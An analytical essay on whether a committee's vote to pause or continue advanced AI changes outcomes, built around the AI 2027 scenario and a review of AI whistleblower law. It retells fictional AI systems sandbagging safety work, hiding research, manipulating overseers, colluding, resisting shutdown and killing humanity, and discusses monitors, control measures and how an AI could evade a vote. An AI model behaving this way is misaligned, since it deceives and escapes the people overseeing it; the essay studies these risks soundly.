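# Pausing or Proceeding with Advanced AI: Do Earlier Choices Settle the Outcome?

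## The decision and the scenarios that describe it

AI companies are building systems that do a growing share of AI research, and some researchers have written detailed scenarios of where this could lead. In several of them, the outcome depends on one decision. Officials, or a body they sit on, learn that the most capable AI system in the country may be deceiving the company that made it. The evidence is incomplete, and a rival is only months behind. They can order a pause, which here means a deliberate, temporary halt to the training, internal use or release of AI systems above some level of capability. Or they can proceed, letting development continue at or near full speed, with or without added safeguards.

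By the time officials decide whether to pause, a lot has usually happened. Spies may have copied an earlier system, the company may rely on the suspect system for its daily work, and the public may have heard almost nothing. So it is unclear whether the officials can still change the outcome, or whether people who acted earlier, with less scrutiny, have in effect already settled it.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such scenario, in which a joint committee of company and government representatives hears the case against the company's newest AI system while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. It also explains most of the technical terms involved in the decision.

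### The technical terms

A modern AI system is a very large artificial neural network. Developers train it rather than writing its behaviour line by line. During training, the network makes predictions or attempts tasks, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside it so that it does better next time. The network usually learns first to predict an enormous amount of internet text, then to respond to instructions, and then to carry out longer tasks such as programming. The resulting numbers are called weights. Anyone with a copy of them can run the system, so theft matters a great deal. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a theft of about three terabytes of weights that takes less than two hours.

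Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the processing those chips supply. People measure a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers meant it to have. Officials face a difficult decision because nobody can look up a system's goals. A company can write down how the system should behave and train it accordingly, but as Kokotajlo and colleagues stress, it cannot check directly whether the training worked. It can only report that the system has behaved well so far. An honest system and one that has learned to look honest to its graders may get the same test results for a long time. The evidence in these stories therefore tends to be circumstantial, and more testing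 may not turn it into proof before the officials have to act.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. *AI 2027* measures this with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which *AI 2027* estimates account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more compute, which keeps growing at its ordinary rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

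The last term is lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival. Recursive self-improvement increases the progress that a month of lead represents. At a multiplier of 50, the figure in the story when the committee meets, two months of work produce about a hundred months of algorithmic progress at the unaided pace, or some eight years, though Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that diminishing returns would reduce this. A company would give up roughly that much progress by halting its research for two months. Continuing for two months would advance a system whose goals may be wrong by the same amount, so the calculation supports arguments both for pausing and for proceeding.

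### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an event. In a 2023 survey, for example, the median AI researcher gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In scenario analysis, practitioners construct several plausible futures and follow each in enough detail to see what people in it would have to deal with. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, recommend that governments treat even forecasts as scenarios to plan for. They compare this to defence planning, in which military staffs prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

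Scenarios take several forms. A single narrative follows one course of events, as in Kokotajlo's 2021 story "What 2026 Looks Like". A branching narrative, such as *AI 2027*, follows one course up to an event called the branch point, then gives two or more continuations. The part before the branch point is the shared opening. A recommended path describes what its writers want governments or companies to do. Kokotajlo and colleagues promised one in later work and warn readers not to mistake either ending of *AI 2027* for a recommendation, though they think slowing down is the better of the two choices.

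Some scenario reports describe a set of contrasting futures. One is *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. The CFG team began with nine yes-or-no questions about the world, including whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether anyone knows how to keep a system aligned once humans can no longer judge its work, and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with outside experts over several months.

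The team deliberately assigned no likelihoods to the scenarios, so counting them does not show how likely an outcome is. For example, they left out worlds in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. They did so because they thought misuse was more relevant for policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because they considered such worlds unlikely. If most scenarios in a set end badly, that may reflect what its makers thought worth preparing for.

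*AI 2027* is something between a scenario and a forecast. Its writers say they aim for predictive accuracy, but 2027 was only their most likely (modal) year for the arrival of human-level AI. Their medians, the years by which they gave it even odds of arriving, were somewhat later. They also think the events they place in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower.

### How a branching story is made

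Kokotajlo and colleagues say they started from the present and wrote the first period, up to the middle of 2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, asking at each step "what would happen next". They scrapped the result and started over many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as officials and executives, and on comments from more than a hundred people. They were not aiming for any particular ending, and they arrived at the "race" ending, in which development continues.

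The team wrote the "slowdown" ending afterwards, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They went back to the branch point and asked instead what would most likely leave humans in control. They found this harder, because they had to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult situation.

The first ending is the writers' guess at what would happen, while the second is their guess at how things could go well from the same point, if they went well at all. The text cannot show how often a vote to slow down would lead to the good ending, because the writers picked that ending and then looked for a way to reach it. Still, a reader who sees the two endings side by side may conclude that one vote separates disaster from safety. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, a critic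 calls the race ending the only realistic path in the piece and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other, though the critic grants that the slowdown ending isn't meant to be realistic. If the critic is right, the vote matters much less than the layout suggests. The critic and the writers disagree about what would follow from the same opening and the same choice, and each branch records what its writers find plausible.

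The shared opening is no evidence that its events had to happen. It is the same in both endings because the writers kept it the same. If they had varied the theft of the weights, or how much the company trusts its AI, and left the committee's vote alone, the theft or the trust would have seemed to decide the outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't claim that the events were inevitable. They explored many other branches while writing, and they invite readers to write their own from wherever the story first seems to go wrong. CFG had an even more practical reason for sharing openings. When two scenarios had similar early years, the team used the same text for both until a distinctive event separated them.

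Up to the end of 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends measured trends in compute and test results. After that it relies increasingly on guesswork. By the branch point, when the committee meets, it has to guess the strategy of AI systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The scenario is therefore most speculative in the part that bears on whether the vote matters.

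### What the method lacks

Sarma and colleagues' review mostly covers surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power, and discusses scenario analysis only briefly in an appendix. The review isn't systematic, and language models drafted most of its prose under human direction and checking, so it is more useful as a guide to the debate than as new evidence. But most of the gaps it lists also apply to scenarios.

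One problem is that nobody can yet score forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work as well as humans or better), because it has not arrived. Kokotajlo's story from 2021 is a partial exception. He and his colleagues say that he got many things wrong in it but anticipated export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. This is their own assessment, and even a good record on technical and industrial trends is weak evidence about how a frightened committee would behave.

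Another problem is the shortage of independent checks. Small teams build the influential models, and outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce them. The problem may be worse for scenarios, because the people who write them talk to each other. CFG's expert group included Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and CFG used projections from *AI 2027* as a ceiling for its own estimates of compute. When two scenarios contain a similar crisis, this is some evidence that a circle of well-informed people finds the crisis plausible, but it should not count as two separate findings.

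Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation about the progress of computer chips, which the industry turned into a schedule that firms felt obliged to keep. A story in which officials race because a rival is close could similarly lead officials who read it to race. Kokotajlo and colleagues deny intending this and hope their scenario does not happen, but it could have this effect anyway.

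Sarma and colleagues' complaint about decisions is the most relevant to a pause. An official who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance learns little about whether she could change that figure. They want forecasters to ask what would happen under one policy and under another, and to combine these conditional questions with scenario planning. A branching story already compares choices in this way, but it lacks probabilities and follows only one course of events for each choice.

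Finally, defenders of detailed scenarios have long argued that concrete steps force critics to name the one they reject. Sceptics answer that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. For example, a story of twenty steps, each 90 per cent likely given those before it, has about a 12 per cent chance of coming true in full. This is a serious objection to reading *AI 2027* as a prediction. It matters less for the question about the vote, which is whether the officials' choice makes a difference if they find themselves in something like this position, however they got there.

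### Three ways in which earlier events can bind a later choice

Path dependence means that the order of earlier events affects which options remain later and how difficult they are to carry out. Suppose a company both trains a dangerous system and tightens its security. Tightening security first may keep thieves from getting the system's weights. If the company trains the system first, thieves may already have the weights by the time security improves, and no later improvement will recover the copy. Lock-in is a stronger condition, in which later decisions can no longer change an outcome, or can do so only with prohibitive difficulty. Path dependence is very common in politics and technology, and most of it never becomes lock-in.

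People who say that the decision "was already made" by the time officials met may have any of three claims in mind.

- **Earlier events limit the options.** Once a rival holds a copy of the weights, officials can still stop their own company from running the system, but they can no longer ensure that nobody runs it. To test a claim like this, one lists what the officials could order and asks whether anyone could carry it out.
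- **Earlier events make one choice more likely.** Officials may have every option open and still be almost certain to proceed, because the rival is close and the advisers they trust favour speed. Evidence for this comes from how people behave, in exercises and in past crises.
- **Earlier events make the choice irrelevant.** Whichever way the officials vote, the same outcome follows, perhaps because the AI system already has enough control to get its way. This is lock-in. Testing it requires a comparison of what happens after each choice, and history only ever supplies one of the two.

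How likely a committee is to proceed is a separate question from whether its vote affects the outcome. A committee might be 95 per cent likely to proceed while everything still depends on its vote, in which case a different chairman or a better briefing could matter a great deal. Its members might also be evenly split over something that no longer makes a difference. The fact that officials were always going to race therefore doesn't show that their vote was irrelevant, and the fact that a story has two endings doesn't show that it mattered.

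The third claim also needs to specify an outcome. A vote could come too late to affect whether anyone builds superintelligence (an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) but still affect which country builds it and how well its engineers understand it.

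## AI 2027: one committee vote and two endings

*AI 2027* follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, which is trying to catch up. By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest system is Agent-4, which the company uses only internally. About 300,000 copies run at roughly fifty times the speed of human thought, so each does about a year of human thinking every week. OpenBrain's human researchers can barely follow what Agent-4 does.

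### The position in September 2027

Agent-4 does most of the company's research, runs much of its daily business and handles its cybersecurity. Giving it the cybersecurity work seemed sensible because Agent-4 is a better hacker than any human and Chinese spies had stolen an earlier model, Agent-2, in February. Copies of the previous system, Agent-3, read every line of code that Agent-4 writes and report anything suspicious, but Agent-3 is much less capable than Agent-4. Few people could notice a problem. In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that about 200 OpenBrain researchers, ten of whom worked on alignment, and 50 government officials knew the best model's full abilities at the start of the year.

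DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. It has about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, while OpenBrain has 20 per cent and all American companies together have 70 per cent. In August, AI systems sped up research tenfold at DeepCent and 25-fold at OpenBrain, and new export restrictions on chips made the gap more likely to grow than to shrink. On these figures, DeepCent catches up only if OpenBrain stops or slows down a lot, but people in the story keep citing the two months as though DeepCent were about to overtake.

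The US government also makes plans before anybody suspects Agent-4. In August the White House works out how it could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to take datacentres from OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain. The Pentagon plans attacks on Chinese datacentres as a last resort. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI "goes rogue", and officials agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty for AI, but the administration prefers to widen the American lead, and Chinese approaches produce no agreement.

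### From the memo to the committee

The first warnings come from Agent-3's tests, which suggest that Agent-4 is holding back on some of its safety research. Monitoring tools that flag thoughts of deception or takeover go off more often than the work would explain. The safety team has also built deceptive models as an experiment and found that its methods could not reliably detect or remove the deception.

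None of this proves that Agent-4 is misaligned. In *AI 2027*, sceptics inside the company argue that the monitoring tools are prone to false alarms, and that the experiment shows only that the team would probably miss a deceptive system, not that it has one. They add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in a secure datacentre with Agent-3 watching it.

The alignment researchers circulate an internal memo. In a series of tense meetings, the safety team asks the company to suspend Agent-4, return to Agent-3, and have it design a system that people can understand, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but they fear that China would take the lead if one company halted alone.

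In October somebody leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. The newspaper also reports test results on the system's abilities, including its potential to help make biological weapons, persuade people and do most office jobs. "AI 2027" doesn't discuss what legal protection the leaker would have, though earlier in the year the company had sidelined or fired people sympathetic to AI safety for fear that they might become whistleblowers.

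In the scenario's 2027, the public already distrusts AI, and Chinese and Russian propaganda accounts add to the anger. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the alignment team. Allied governments discover that Washington has been showing them obsolete models. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

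The White House was nervous before the leak because the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised it. It now worries about misalignment, job losses and OpenBrain's power. It expands an existing contract to create the joint Oversight Committee. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. It then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has established oversight. The committee has not yet decided anything about Agent-4.

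The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, which OpenBrain has never released. This pause would be narrow, because OpenBrain could still train other systems. The researchers argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that Agent-4 may be misaligned, and that the whole project depends on it. They see a serious chance that AI takes over if the company keeps trusting Agent-4.

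Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is close behind. A slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. Both seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

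The compromise probably matters as much as the arguments. A member who takes the warning seriously but doesn't want to lose to China can support the compromise and feel she has chosen a middle course, although in practice it means proceeding. According to AI 2027's summary, the company leaders and senior defence officials who make the decision would also give up a lot of power by slowing the research.

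### Six votes to continue

In the first completed ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue internal use of Agent-4. OpenBrain announces extra safety measures, and its leaders are easily satisfied. They amend the document that sets out how the model should behave and retrain the model a little with a new technique. The warning signs go away, but the misalignment remains. Agent-4 works more cautiously, and its main task is now to design its successor. The alignment team grows more suspicious and writes more urgent memos, which the company ignores as it did the earlier ones.

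Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. In November, after some debate, OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work inside the company. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans, and it keeps alarming evidence from the committee while quickly supplying reassuring evidence that is well presented. The members are easy to persuade because they have already decided that things are probably fine. Nothing bad has happened since, and China is still only a few months behind. (The text dates this decision to "months ago", though by its own dates only weeks have passed.) The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy.

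DeepCent is three months behind. China's General Secretary understands that American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have also made him afraid of misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public wants talks, but when OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" he nods in agreement.

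AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Agent-5 could attempt a coup that month, but people could still shut it down, so it makes itself useful to members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals. In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own side to build more weapons and robot factories. In 2029 they arrange a peace under which both countries replace their systems with Consensus-1, which the AIs design together. It serves those AIs, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

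### Six votes to slow down

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, to slow down and reassess, because of public pressure and its members' own fears. The faction that wants speed remains strong, and OpenBrain doesn't shut Agent-4 down at once. It first locks the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, so that they have to write to each other in English, which weaker models can read.

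OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies the project's expertise by five and reduces groupthink. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research, and the copies contradict each other because they can't coordinate a story. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to understand the inner workings of AI systems, and that it hid this to shape its successor. This is enough for OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down, though Kokotajlo and Lifland comment that it would be far more than enough for most people.

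In the slowdown ending, the committee acts while the evidence of misalignment is still circumstantial, and the work that slowing down allows then produces strong evidence. Critics of a pause were right that the case was unproven when the committee voted. The same proof was there to find in the other ending, but a small team had to look for it in a system that kept getting more capable.

The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up AI research about 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4, up from 50 in September. Safer-1 is misaligned too, because its training is largely the same, but the team would quickly notice any plotting and can study exactly how its goals went wrong. According to the notes, the team enlists Agent-4, the system under suspicion, to help train Safer-1, because people can no longer keep up with frontier research unaided and believe they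 can keep Agent-4 under control. This doesn't fit well with the main text, in which Agent-4 is already shut down and older models carry on the work.

OpenBrain has spent October training a weaker model than the one it had in September, and DeepCent has been catching up. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent. The companies' leaders accept nominal payments and don't sue, in return for a place in the merged project. By December OpenBrain has lost its lead, as the opponents of slowing down had predicted, and DeepCent's systems are about as capable as its own. But OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent.

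After that, a lot goes right. In January 2028 the enlarged team finds a training method that gives the next system, Safer-2, the intended goals. By February OpenBrain is slowly pulling ahead again. The President asks the newest model for options and chooses to race and win rather than make a deal with China. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April with Safer-4. Some people beg for more time to check Safer-4 and don't get it, but the system turns out to have the right goals. DeepCent's system has the wrong ones, and it secretly betrays its own government in return for a share of the resources in space. The world gets peace and great wealth, and a small committee controls the AI that provides them.

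### What the vote changes

The table compares the two endings, starting with what they share.

| | Committee votes to continue | Committee votes to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Memo, leak, backlash and creation of the committee | Same | Same |
| DeepCent at the time of the vote | Two months behind | Two months behind |
| China's AI programme | Continues | Continues |
| US–China pause in late 2027 | The President refuses it | Neither side trusts the other to keep it |
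| Military and robot build-up | Begins in 2028 | Begins in 2028 |
| Later US–China treaty | 2029, around a jointly designed AI | 2028, around a jointly designed AI |
| Agent-4 | Stays in use and designs Agent-5 | Loses its shared memory, then shut down |
| Alignment researchers | About ten with access | Dozens more, later hundreds |
| Next system | Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 | Safer-1, misaligned but readable |
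| OpenBrain's share of world compute | No merger; about 20% at the vote | 50% after the merger |
| OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent | Three months in November | None in December, regained from February |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Position around 2030 | Almost everyone is dead | People survive; a committee may hold lasting power |

According to the dates in the table, the vote to slow down delays superintelligence by about four months. Research continues throughout both endings, and OpenBrain is racing again by February. The slowdown mainly changes what sort of system does the research and how many people can check it.

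In AI 2027, the attempt at a pause treaty with China fails whichever way the committee votes. In one ending, the United States has a lead and the President sees no reason to stop. In the other, it has no lead, and American and Chinese diplomats discuss a halt, a joint project and an international regulator. Their engineers think verification could work, but the two governments do nothing because neither wants to look as if it is giving in or is convinced that technical checks would stop the other from cheating.

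Beijing also faces a decision much like the committee's, and the committee's vote doesn't control it. In the slowdown ending, Chinese leaders know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect their own model has the same fault. They can't slow down without falling further behind, so they order DeepCent to use an alignment method meant to barely slow its work, and the method fails. OpenBrain's chief executive had offered a similar compromise. The world survives the failure partly because the American system is stronger and has better goals.

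### What the writers say about chance

The vote only takes place because somebody noticed a problem. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it "very plausible that such scheming would not be caught". They point out that Agent-4 is already somewhat better than humans at the relevant work. They don't know how much effort or expertise a leading company would put into looking for scheming, or how much a misaligned system would need to do to pass on its goals. In the story, Agent-4 lies about some of its research, but perhaps it could succeed by doing less, which would leave less evidence to find.

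Without the discovery, there is no memo to leak, so the public doesn't react and no committee hears the case. OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 without anyone having chosen to take the risk. Both published endings therefore start from a fairly lucky position, and AI 2027 treats a third course of events, with no vote at all, as very plausible.

Other uncertainties point towards a better outcome. In March 2027 OpenBrain makes its models more capable by letting them reason in a form that humans can't read. *AI 2027* says that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be considerably more optimistic. In that case the committee might have had something close to proof in October. The strength of its evidence therefore depends on an engineering choice that OpenBrain made seven months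 earlier. *AI 2027* also calls it quite plausible that a system like Agent-4 would care about human wellbeing to some extent, in which case losing control of it might be less deadly.

AI 2027 favors slowing down but doesn't endorse much of what follows in that ending, which it says makes optimistic technical assumptions. The ending also depends on luck, hard work on alignment and virtuous people winning the power struggles. AI 2027 doesn't say whether such people win. The committee may hand its power back to elected institutions or keep it for good, and the scenario treats both as plausible.

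Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, was calling for superintelligence to be delayed until 2040. It wants slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. The slowdown ending, by contrast, gains four months and brings the leading American projects together, so it is a poor guide to what its writers want.

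### Would Agent-4 have let the vote go against it?

Soon after the scenario came out, a reader on an online forum raised a problem with the slowdown ending. The reader argued that Agent-4 is smarter than the people deciding its fate, runs much of the company, and wants to stay in use, so it should have seen the vote coming and acted beforehand.

One of the scenario's writers replied that he had already considered this and decided not to change the story. He said Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but much less good at corporate politics, and the committee might decide in private and lock the shared memory before Agent-4 could react. Trying to escape or hack its way out earlier would have been very risky for Agent-4. He added that if Agent-4 could sway the humans, the result would look like the race ending, so the objection is really to the plausibility of the slowdown ending.

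The reader answered that doing nothing was risky too, if there was a real chance that the committee would vote for a slowdown. Agent-4 could have prepared a way out, let a competitor obtain a copy of it, or quietly helped the faction that wanted speed. Locking the memory would take planning and testing, and it is hard to see how the company would hide that from the system in charge of its security. The writer granted that these strategies were plausible, although none had come up in the team's tabletop exercises, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He thought the first two might be riskier for Agent-4 than political influence. He called the objection the best the team had received so far.

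I find the point about uneven abilities plausible but not very reassuring.

 

The story gives it some support, since no system outclasses every human group at office politics until Agent-5, a month later. But the newspaper report in October lists persuasion among Agent-4's alarming abilities, and since the summer OpenBrain had been taking Agent-3's advice on managing relations with the government. A system doesn't need exceptional political skill to sway one or two members of a divided committee, particularly if both factions are using it to prepare their arguments.

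A later story from the same group, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), addresses part of the problem. It gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each a month behind, and departs from the original when OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. A reader's comment on the story describes the changed premise as "Agent-4's resistance". On that premise, winning the vote is no longer enough, because the committee also has to get its order carried out.

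### What a swing of two votes can show about lock-in

Ten people vote, and two of them changing sides is enough to reverse the result. If only one did, the committee would be tied, and AI 2027 doesn't say what would happen then. It also doesn't describe any difference in circumstances that would explain the change. Public pressure and fear of misalignment lead the committee to slow down in one ending, but both are just as strong in the other. AI 2027 assumes the two members switch in order to compare what follows.

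The comparison shows that AI 2027 evidently treats stopping Agent-4 as still possible in October, despite the earlier events, including the theft of Agent-2, which had already put a strong model in Chinese hands. In the slowdown ending, the committee has the authority to act, the company obeys, and Agent-3 is available to take over. If the objection about Agent-4's influence is right, AI 2027 may be wrong that Agent-4 could still be stopped.

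The vote margin is not evidence of how likely a slowdown was. A 9–1 vote to continue would have led to the same race ending, and AI 2027 could still have reversed the vote for the slowdown ending. The only hint about likelihood is that the race ending, in which the committee votes to continue, was written without a result in mind.

The two endings also can't show how much the vote achieves by itself, because so much else changes after it. If the committee voted to slow down but the other American companies fought the merger in court, OpenBrain would be level with DeepCent in December, with a weaker though more readable system and without the compute advantage that the merger brings. It would then be under intense pressure to bring back something like Agent-4. And if the alignment method of January 2028 had failed, slowing down might still have led to a misaligned superintelligence, a few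 months later than racing would have.

Another variation keeps the October vote to continue but has the President accept the Chinese offer in November. AI 2027 places the last plausible chance of human control in December, so humans could still keep control after the vote. But the vote makes stopping harder, because by November the members who voted to continue would have to reverse their own decision, and much of their evidence would come from Agent-5.

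## How warnings reach the people who decide

In *AI 2027*, the warning about Agent-4 reaches the committee after somebody leaks a memo to the press, but it could have failed at several points. The researchers might have noticed nothing, or kept quiet to protect their jobs. Their managers might have dismissed what they found. The memo might have reached officials after Agent-5 was already in use. The leaker may also have broken a contract or the law by going to the press. Whistleblower law, which protects insiders who report danger or wrongdoing, mainly addresses the fear that keeps people quiet and does much less about the other failures.

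### Noticing a danger and being believed

In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why developers can't simply fix each problem as it appears. He answered that some failures stay hidden until it is too late, because a capable system might realise that it is misaligned and conceal this. The people best placed to raise an alarm would then have nothing to report, even if the law protected them well.

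When warning signs are visible, a project can depend less on one employee's courage if it decides in advance what staff must report. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sketches rules for a hypothetical US government project. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Companies already test on a similar schedule. In 2025, OpenAI's published framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

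Getting a report believed is harder, since the evidence may be circumstantial and managers have reasons to prefer the reassuring interpretation. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows a procedure from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where an employee can take a technical objection to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and appeal if the panel rejects it. In the AI project, a surrogate could argue the case so that the employee stayed anonymous. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the company keeps ignoring the alignment team's memos. Requiring the company to respond would at least make them harder to ignore.

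### What speaking out has cost

In 2024 Kokotajlo left his research job at OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because it covers illegal conduct, and the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

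Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, treat the case as part of a pattern. The public facts fit either account, but other employees may still take the firing as a warning.

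Employees now talk about the general dangers much more openly than they did in 2024. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies backed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he didn't want to contribute to a race with OpenAI to build systems that people might not be able to control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, though he thought Anthropic was trying its best.

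Coxon and Hubinger gave their judgement of where the industry is heading without needing secret documents. An official can weigh that judgement but can't easily check it. To decide about a particular system, the official needs its test results and monitoring logs, which confidentiality agreements usually cover.

Even when officials hear a warning, it doesn't determine what they decide. Axios reported that on the day of Coxon's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. His argument was about China, so more evidence of danger might not have changed his mind.

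### What the law protects in December 2026

California's SB 53 is the American law that most directly addresses this situation. Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models* lists it as in force since 1 January 2026. It gives special protection to "covered employees", the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but not proof.

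Catastrophic risk is narrowly defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or evading its developer's control. A covered employee may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

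Other employees can report violations of the law, including SB 53's own rules against misleading statements about safety. But *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, finds it unclear who is "covered". The term might include everyone who works on information security, or only part of a safety team. Contractors get no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, that were publicly known to have trained a model large enough for the law to apply.

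An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must show that her report probably contributed to what the company did to her. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. She can also ask a court for a temporary order, which stays in effect even if the company appeals. The lawsuit is the only real deterrent for a company with billions in revenue, because the state can fine it at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53.

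A lawful report may also stop with its first recipient. The Attorney General may forward it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but doesn't have to. Before forwarding it, they must weigh trade secrets and national security. LawAI adds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company is dangerous but hasn't broken the law.

The European Union protects more people, sometimes including those who go to the press. Since 2 August 2026, its 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive covers employees, contractors and former staff, as well as relatives who might face retaliation over a report. Insiders can report to national authorities or to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The office opened an anonymous reporting channel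 in November 2025.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects an insider who goes public if she has reported to an authority and it hasn't taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She doesn't have to wait if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent. But the directive covers breaches of EU law, so it may not protect someone who reports a danger that involves no breach. It also works through each member state's national law, and it's doubtful how much it could help an employee in San Francisco.

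The United States still has no federal law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and it was referred to the Senate's health and labour committee. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending on 5 November. If it hasn't passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect close oversight of AI companies, though it is unclear what legislation will follow.

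The bill would cover contractors and allow reports to any member of Congress. An employee who won her case could get her job back, double back pay and damages. The company couldn't use a confidentiality agreement to punish a protected report. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but point out several gaps. The bill leaves out outside evaluators who work for another organisation rather than the developer, which could include some of those AI companies have promised to embed. It also leaves out violations of state law, although the states have passed most of the relevant rules.

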